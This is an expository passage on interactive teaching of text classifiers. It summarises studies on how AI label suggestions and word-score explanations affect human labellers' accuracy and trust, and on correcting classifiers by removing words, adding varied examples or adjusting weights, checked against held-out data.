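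People who saw suggestions were no faster, but they were generally more confident in their answers. They accepted the suggestions so often that the overall distribution of labels changed significantly. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made no notable difference to how helpful they found the suggestions. People with suggestions failed basic checks of understanding about as often as people without them, so such checks would not have revealed the suggestions' effect on the labels.

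When the researchers tested the language model against the labels it had influenced, its measured performance rose significantly. A classifier's measured accuracy would also rise if a teacher checked it on a sample labelled with its predictions in view. The effect is likely to be greatest for texts with several plausible labels, as in this experiment. The interface should hide the predictions while the teacher labels a test sample.

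Experience with a poor model may not make people more cautious. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected labels that an AI system had suggested for tables of emissions data. The accuracy of the suggestions on the first three screens had no effect on how people handled the next seven. People who liked AI less were more accurate overall because they corrected more of its mistakes, but this comparison covers only the minority of participants who answered the questions about their attitudes.

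### Deciding whether the classifier is ready

Ghai and colleagues, whose trust ratings appear earlier, studied these problems during teaching. Participants taught an early model and a mature one to predict from a table of facts whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year, answering 20 questions for each model. One group only supplied labels, another saw the model's prediction with a bar chart of the factors behind it, and a third group of twelve saw the prediction alone.

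The early model had learned from two labelled examples and was initially 50% to 55% accurate. The mature model had learned from about 200 correct answers supplied by the researchers. Uncertainty sampling chose each question, and the model retrained after every answer. Participants first practised on 20 cases with the correct answers shown, and they could look up how often people with each characteristic earned more than $80,000.

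The model was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each fact about a person. To explain a prediction, the software multiplied each fact's value by its weight and showed the five largest results as bars. Another bar showed the model's starting value, before any facts were added. The bars showed exact contributions, whereas LIME or SHAP scores for a more complicated classifier would introduce their own errors.

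| Model | Display | Final model accuracy | Labels that matched the model's prediction | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | None | 67.0% | 55.0% | 66.7% |
| Early | Prediction | 64.2% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| Early | Prediction and bars | 64.0% | 62.9% | 63.3% |
| Mature | None | 80.4% | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| Mature | Prediction | 80.8% | 55.8% | 58.8% |
| Mature | Prediction and bars | 80.3% | 60.0% | 55.0% |

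Explanations made only small differences to the model's final accuracy, none statistically significant, and 20 answers could hardly improve the mature model whatever the teacher saw. But teachers who had done well in the practice cases gave more accurate labels when they saw the bars than when they saw only the prediction, while those who had done badly gave less accurate labels and agreed with more of the model's wrong predictions. The result for agreement with wrong predictions was only just significant, and the groups were small.

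The clearest benefit was in judging whether the model was ready. People who saw the bars trusted the mature model more than the early one, mainly because the bars lowered trust in the early model, since their trust in the mature model was no higher than that of people who only supplied labels. People who saw predictions without bars trusted the early model more, rating it 3.8 out of 5 on average and the mature one 2.7, even though the mature model was more accurate.

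Among people who only supplied labels, those with no experience of AI trusted the model especially strongly. Those who saw the bars trusted it more appropriately. A beginner may therefore benefit from seeing an early classifier's poor reasons, even if the display doesn't improve the labels.

Teachers who judge a classifier's readiness by the questions it selects may think it is much worse than it is. Uncertainty sampling had selected the hardest cases, so people labelled only 54% to 59% of the mature model's questions correctly, even though the model was about 80% accurate on its test data.

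The extra information also had drawbacks. People who only supplied labels rated their satisfaction with teaching the mature model 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.4 for those who saw the bars. The drop was significant only among people who said they didn't enjoy demanding thinking. The bars increased mental effort mainly for people who already knew something about AI, perhaps because they studied them more carefully.

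To reduce anchoring, Ghai and colleagues suggest letting people judge an example before they see the explanation, or showing only some of the important factors without the prediction. A text-teaching interface could show the question first, record the teacher's label, and then reveal the classifier's label and word scores. The teacher could still change their label, but would have to compare the classifier's label with the one they had already chosen.

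People may recommend a flawed model even when its explanations make them uneasy. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sold animal classifiers. The participants saw photos, predictions and highlighted pixels, and rated how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. For a model that relied on the background, most participants said the highlights were not where they expected. The median rating was 2 or 3 out of 5, depending on the explanation method, and some participants still recommended the model.

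They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with median ratings of 1 or 2, but said they did so because of its predictions. In a separate test, the researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label and found that the highlights for the same image looked much the same with its correct and incorrect labels. Word scores may therefore be little help to a teacher looking for labels entered by mistake.

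### What people wanted to tell the model

Ghai and colleagues also invited comments on the explanations. The twelve people who saw the bars left 258 comments on 480 questions. About 45% contained no usable feedback, often because they only expressed agreement or disagreement. The researchers sorted the rest by what people wanted to change or question:

| Kind of comment | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
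| The size of a weight | 81 | Marriage should count for less |
| Whether a factor should count, or in which direction | 28 | Being female should not lower the prediction |
| The order of several factors | 12 | Occupation should matter more than marital status |
| How factors work together | 10 | Working hours matter less in farming |
| How the factors lead to the prediction | 6 | All the bars seem to favour a high income |
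| Changes between explanations | 5 | The weight of the same job keeps changing |

People who saw only the prediction wrote mostly about occupation, which wasn't always the most important factor in the model's prediction. The bars led people to comment on a wider range of factors, especially those with surprising weights. Most of the useful comments still concerned just one factor. People seldom suggested a factor that wasn't on the screen, so a display that omits an important word may keep the teacher from mentioning it.

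Some comments revealed problems with the chart. One person complained that "literally all of the information points to earning more than 80,000". They had overlooked the bar for the starting point, which counted strongly against a high income because most people in the data earned less. An interface that shows only the largest word scores can confuse people in the same way if many smaller scores, or the classifier's starting point, outweigh them.

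Participants also rated each explanation, and gave lower ratings when the model's prediction was wrong. The ratings added some information beyond the participants' labels, because people tended to rate an explanation higher when they wrongly rejected a correct prediction than when they rightly rejected an incorrect one. This difference was only marginally significant, but cases where a teacher rejects a label and still finds the explanation reasonable may be worth rechecking.

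### Why explanations help with some judgements

Subject knowledge explains part of the difference between these experiments. Crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of religion could see that "Posting" had nothing to do with atheism. Someone who knows little about incomes can't easily tell whether marriage should have a long bar, so a confident-looking chart may make a wrong prediction more convincing. In Quizbowl, experts could also recognise bad guesses that misled novices.

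The flaw also has to be visible in the display. *Exploiting and Guiding User Interaction in Interactive Machine Teaching* (Zhou, 2022) describes two image classifiers that both correctly recognised a cup with about 70% confidence. The confidence display gave no hint of any difference between them, but a heatmap clearly showed that one had used the cup and the other had used the masked face of the person holding it. A heatmap would be much less useful if the fault were a blurred background or the length of a text.

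People also need a way to check the answer. Cohen and colleagues found a very different result when they replaced the visual puzzles with logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. They gave 80 students ten questions each, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, which were right 60% of the time. Students who saw only the answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw the model's written explanations scored 72.5%. The students with explanations corrected 47.5% of the model's mistakes, compared with 27.5% for those without.

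A written argument may help with a logic question because readers can compare each step with the text. A written account of a visual pattern is harder to check. But Cohen and colleagues used different models and explanations in the two experiments, so the type of task may not be the only cause of the difference. Explanations written by experts raised the LSAT score only to 55.5%, so an argument alone was not enough. A list of word scores gives the teacher even less to check, because it contains no argument for why the label is right.

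Someone who teaches a text classifier can usually tell the correct label by reading the text. They need word scores more when the classifier gets a question right than when it gets one wrong, because a correct label doesn't show whether the classifier used the question's meaning or just the word "assignment".

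## Correcting the classifier from what is shown

When a classifier gives the right label for a bad reason, confirming the label does little to correct the reason. Suppose the classifier files "How do I turn in an assignment?" under submission, but the word scores show that it relied on "assignment". The teacher agrees with the label and objects only to the word. Software can use that objection to correct the classifier by removing the word, changing its weight, or adding examples in which the word varies and the label stays the same.

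### Removing words

To remove a word, software deletes it from every text before training and before each prediction. This works with any classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on their classifier for posts about atheism and Christianity, which had done badly on web pages because it relied on message headers.

Crowdworkers with no machine learning expertise each saw ten posts, with ten important words per post, and marked the words the classifier shouldn't use. Ten people examined the original classifier, and the software trained a new classifier for each person without the words they had marked. Five people then examined each of the ten new classifiers, which produced 50 more, and a third round produced 250. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of human work.

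Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers didn't know those pages existed. The classifiers' accuracies also moved closer together from round to round. Several rounds were useful because removing one shortcut can expose another. Even without the headers, a classifier trained on these posts relied on the names of people who posted often, and a teacher would see that only after retraining.

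The gains were larger when software chose posts that covered many influential words than when it chose posts at random. Ten random posts have a 60% chance of missing a word that appears in 5% of posts, while common words may take up space in several explanations. Over three rounds, a chain of workers saw at most 300 words. They removed 200 on average with the posts chosen for coverage and 157 with the random ones. At least half of the workers chose 174 of the 200, and all of them chose 68.

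These workers removed about two-thirds of the words they saw, so the classifier must have been relying largely on words that looked irrelevant. Workers would find fewer easy corrections to make in a better classifier. The experiment also had no group that spent the same 11 minutes labelling more posts, so it doesn't show that removing words was the best use of the time.

### Varying a word and keeping the label

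Removing a word is a blunt correction because the word disappears for every label. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) proposed adding training examples instead. In their method, CAIPI, active learning chooses a text, and the teacher sees the predicted label with a LIME explanation. If the label is wrong, the teacher corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation includes irrelevant words, the teacher marks them. The software then adds several copies of the text to the training data, each with the same label but with a marked word changed.

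For "How do I turn in an assignment?", the teacher marks "assignment", and the software might add these questions under submission:

- How do I turn in an exam?
- How do I turn in a quiz?
- How do I turn in an essay?

"Turn in" is now common to all four questions, while "assignment" appears in only one. But copies for a single label may not be enough. Suppose the training data has ten submission questions, all containing "assignment", and ten questions about estimated time, all containing "exam". The table shows how many questions contain each word as the software adds copies:

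| Training data | Label | assignment | exam | quiz | essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Submission | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Estimated time | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies of submission questions only | Submission | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| | Estimated time | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies of both kinds | Submission | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| | Estimated time | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If only the submission questions are copied, "assignment" still appears only in questions about submission, and so do "quiz" and "essay". The classifier needs these words less, but no training example counts against using them. Submission also has four times as many examples as estimated time, which may bias the classifier towards it. If both kinds of question are copied, the four words no longer help to distinguish the labels. A teacher who marks a word in one question should therefore also supply questions that use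 it under other labels.

The teacher also has to check that each new sentence still fits its label. Jill Watson's teaching system used a similar method, replacing inconsequential words with ones from BERT, and it reduced errors only slightly.

Teso and Kersting tested the idea on 70,000 pictures of clothing, each with a small patch added to one corner. In the training pictures, the patch's shade depended on the type of clothing, but in the test pictures it was random. A neural network trained without corrections was 48% accurate. Adding one copy of each training picture with a randomly shaded patch raised this to 82%, and adding more copies raised it above 85%. The software corrected every training picture, so these results show what complete corrections can achieve rather than what a teacher could do in an hour.

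Another test used two rules for labelling pictures. Under one, a picture was positive if its four corners had the same colour; under the other, it was positive if three pixels along the top had different colours. The data included only pictures that satisfied both rules or neither, so labels alone could not show which rule was intended. Corrections moved one classifier clearly towards the intended rule but had little effect on another, which tended to spread its weights over many features. Corrections that work on a fast stand-in may therefore fail on the model that replaces it.

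For text, Teso and Kersting used posts about atheism and Christianity with the headers and footers removed. LIME's explanations matched the relevant words better with corrections than without. But a program chose the relevant words, about a fifth of the vocabulary, and supplied the corrections without mistakes or omissions. Teso and Kersting suggest giving the added examples less weight when real teachers may be wrong.

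### Changing a word's weight

People often want to adjust a word's influence instead of removing it. In the study by Ghai and colleagues, the most common usable comments were about the size of a weight. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) presents EluciDebug, an email sorter that lets people adjust a word's influence. A bar chart shows how strongly each word is associated with each of two folders, and users can drag the bars up or down and add or remove words.

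EluciDebug uses naive Bayes, a simple classifier that estimates how likely each word is under each label:

P(word | label) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

Here F is the number of times the word occurs in training texts with that label, and p is a small number, usually 1, that keeps the probability from being zero. The sums run over all words in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has 20 words, the submission questions contain 100 words in total, and "turn" occurs 6 times. Its probability is (1 + 6) / (20 + 100) = 0.058. If the teacher drags the bar up and the software raises p for "turn" to 7, the probability becomes 13/126 = 0.103. This has the same effect as six more occurrences of "turn" in submission questions. As the user labels more messages, EluciDebug recalculates p so that the adjustment keeps its influence.

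The explanations are specific to naive Bayes classifiers. They show the word probabilities and the number of messages in each folder, which are exactly what the classifier uses to make a prediction. A large neural network has no such number for each word, so users would have no equivalent bar to drag.

Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to teach the program to separate messages about hockey from messages about baseball. The program started with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty of the people used the full version, while the other 37 could only label messages and saw no explanations. On average, those with the full version added 34.5 words, removed 8.2 and adjusted weights 18.3 times.

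| | Full version | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, on average | 47 | 182 |
| F1 score with a short list of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 score with every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

During the session, both groups' classifiers used a short list of words, and those trained with the full version did better. The researchers later retrained the classifiers on each person's labels alone, using every word in the labelled messages. The labels-only group's classifiers then did better, because that group had labelled nearly four times as many messages. Even for people with the full version, the retrained classifiers scored slightly higher than the ones they had adjusted by hand. Editing words is therefore most useful when examples are scarce. When labels are quick to give, a teacher may do better to keep labelling and let the classifier use every word.

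The full version helped people understand the classifier. They scored 52% higher on a test of how it made predictions, and they noticed words that affected the result despite having no obvious connection to the subject. But the word controls seem to have discouraged labelling, and three people labelled nothing.

Teachers can also contribute words that aren't on the screen. In *Behavioral Factors in Interactive Training of Text Classifiers*, Settles and Zhu studied crowdworkers using DUALIST, a program that let them label texts, label suggested words or type in their own. On science messages with four labels, they trained significantly better classifiers in six minutes than people who could only label texts. On film reviews, the two groups' classifiers did not differ significantly after ten minutes.

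The people who typed in many words of their own trained the best classifiers for film reviews, and they tended to cover both labels evenly. Labelling more of the suggested words had little effect. People chose how many words to add, so those who added many may simply have been better teachers. Still, a box for typing in words is easy to provide, and the teacher may think of words that no explanation has shown, such as "hand in" or "upload".

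### What correcting does to the teacher

Seeing a classifier's faults without being able to correct them can be frustrating. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues ran two experiments with 180 crowdworkers each. Participants reviewed 20 emails about hockey or baseball, along with the classifier's predictions. Half also saw the three words most important to the prediction highlighted in each email. Within each half, a third gave no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the labels, and a third named three words that should matter and the label each word supported.

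The first experiment used a classifier that was 76.5% accurate. Highlighting words increased frustration and reduced trust, and giving either kind of feedback had the opposite effect, so highlighting with no way to respond was the worst combination. Much of the frustration came from the classifier's poor quality, which the highlighted words made more obvious. Lower trust in a poor classifier may be appropriate, so a designer shouldn't hide the words just to keep teachers satisfied.

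In the second experiment, the classifier was 94.4% accurate, and neither highlighting nor feedback significantly affected frustration. But people who had to name important words without seeing the classifier's important words highlighted trusted it less than people who had neither highlighting nor feedback. A teacher may reasonably wonder why such detailed help is necessary if the classifier's predictions are usually right.

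The classifier didn't change during the sessions, so these reactions weren't responses to actual improvement. Smith-Renner and colleagues applied the feedback afterwards. For each word a participant had named, they raised its weight by 20% for the chosen label and lowered it by 20% for the other.

| Classifier | Original accuracy | With participants' labels | With participants' words |
|---|---|---|---|
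| Weaker | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| Stronger | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

Naming words improved the classifiers somewhat more than labelling did. Seeing the highlighting made a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in either experiment. With the weaker classifier, about 77% of the words people chose weren't among its top three. For this simple task, people already knew which words distinguished hockey from baseball, and the display added little. They didn't have to find a hidden shortcut, which would have required seeing which words the classifier was using.

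Many participants also misunderstood how the classifier learns. In the first experiment, 53% of those who gave no feedback expected it to correct its earlier mistake on an email. One person wrote that such programs "get better as they function". An interface should therefore show the teacher when retraining has happened and which predictions changed.

Honeycutt and colleagues tested whether correcting a classifier changes people's opinion of it. In two text experiments, with 144 crowdworkers and 94 computing students, participants reviewed 45 passages from history and computer science textbooks. They saw the predicted subject and the five words that contributed most to that prediction. The researchers had reversed the weights of "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture", so that these words counted as evidence for history. One group gave no feedback, another corrected labels and rated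 the words, and a third also edited the word list.

The groups' trust and estimates of accuracy didn't differ significantly in either experiment. All three groups had the false impression of progress described earlier, including the people who weren't told of any updates. That impression may have come from getting used to the classifier's reasoning. It can't have come from seeing corrections take effect, because the updates between rounds were fake.

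In a similar experiment, which used photographs and had 107 participants, those who corrected boxes around faces had a more negative view of how the system had changed than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. Honeycutt and colleagues also report lower trust, but their detailed results show no significant difference in trust. They suggest that correcting an obvious mistake makes it more memorable, while choosing relevant words is partly a matter of opinion. This remains a hypothesis because the experiments differed in other ways.

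A new classifier makes most of its mistakes early, which could affect how carefully people correct it later. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues tested this in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) with 713 people who confirmed or moved boxes around faces in blurred photographs. In one experiment, 359 people reviewed 40 pictures in which the proportion of correct boxes rose from 40% to 80%, fell from 80% to 40% or stayed at 60%. Their corrections were almost equally good in all three cases, with an average overlap with the correct boxes of 76%, 76% and 75%.

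The clearest effect was a small one on difficult pictures with a wrong box. People who had seen most of the errors early kept slightly less close to the system's box, with an average overlap of 19% compared with 24% in the other groups. In the other experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed the system had updated in between. The order of the errors had no effect on how much they agreed with the system in the second session. These results suggest that a poor start need not spoil later corrections. The study needs repeating with text, though, because the importance of a word is harder to judge than the position of a face.

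### When a correction does harm

A word can look irrelevant and still be good evidence. Qu, Arguello and Wang give the example of "problems", which predicts a positive opinion in product reviews, perhaps because satisfied customers write "no problems". A teacher who removed it would discard a useful clue. Similarly, "in" looks trivial in "How do I turn in an assignment?", but without it the classifier has less evidence to distinguish that question from "Whose turn is it to present?"

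Expertise in machine learning doesn't prevent such mistakes. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) asked 25 people with machine learning experience to decide whether a film review classifier should keep each of 56 words. For each word, participants saw how removing it would change the F1 score on 100 development reviews, which the classifier hadn't trained on. They removed about half of the words.

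| Reviews used for scoring | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 development reviews, with scores shown during editing | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| 2,500 test reviews, kept until the end | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The classifier appeared to improve on the reviews people were watching, but it did slightly worse on new test reviews. That drop wasn't statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that the edits brought no reliable benefit. In simulations, Wu and colleagues found that such edits helped slightly with 500 examples for training and development, and hurt slightly with 5,000. A well-trained classifier has already learned which words are useful, so a person's guess adds less.

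Ribeiro and colleagues' crowdworkers did better because their classifier relied on headers that would be missing in real use. In Wu and colleagues' study, the training and test reviews came from the same collection, so a word that helped with one was likely to help with the other. Removing words is most promising when the teacher knows the training texts differ from those the classifier will receive.

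A teacher can also mistakenly correct a fault that exists only in the explanation. LIME may include a word in one run and omit it in the next, or the word may matter to the stand-in but not to the final model. Teso and Kersting ran LIME ten times for each explanation and kept the words it selected most often. It also helps to test a word in a few altered texts before removing it. Explanations from the first few rounds need particular caution because the classifier has learned so little, and Teso and Kersting recommend hiding explanations until the classifier has had some training.

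Raising a word's weight can be risky too. Suppose "Tuesday" happens to occur in four of the first ten submission questions and in no others. The display shows it as evidence for submission, and the teacher, remembering that some deadlines fall on Tuesdays, raises its weight. The same coincidence then affects the classifier twice, first through the examples and again through the teacher's change.

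### Checking corrections on held-out examples

The teacher can catch harmful corrections by testing the classifier before and after each correction on a labelled sample of real texts kept out of training, like the one suggested for checking confidence. If the sample comes from the same source as the training data, it may contain the same shortcut. A classifier that stops using the shortcut can then score lower even though it has improved, as happened with the religion posts.

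The most informative comparison is between the predictions a correction fixes and those it breaks. If a correction fixes nine of 100 held-out questions and breaks three, accuracy rises by six points. But if fixes and breaks were equally likely, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about one time in seven. With 15 fixed and three broken, it would occur less than one time in a hundred. Most single-word corrections change too few predictions for this test, so it makes sense to test several together. The teacher can then read the questions the classifier now gets wrong, which may show that a removed word was useful.

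Repeated checking makes the sample a less reliable test, because the teacher keeps changes that happen to suit those texts. Wu and colleagues avoided this by using one set for feedback during editing and another for the final score. A teacher could do the same on a smaller scale, with 100 questions to check after each batch of changes and another 100 to use only once, before the classifier goes into service. If the first set shows that a batch made the classifier worse, the teacher needs to be able to reverse it, which is why EluciDebug has unlimited undo.
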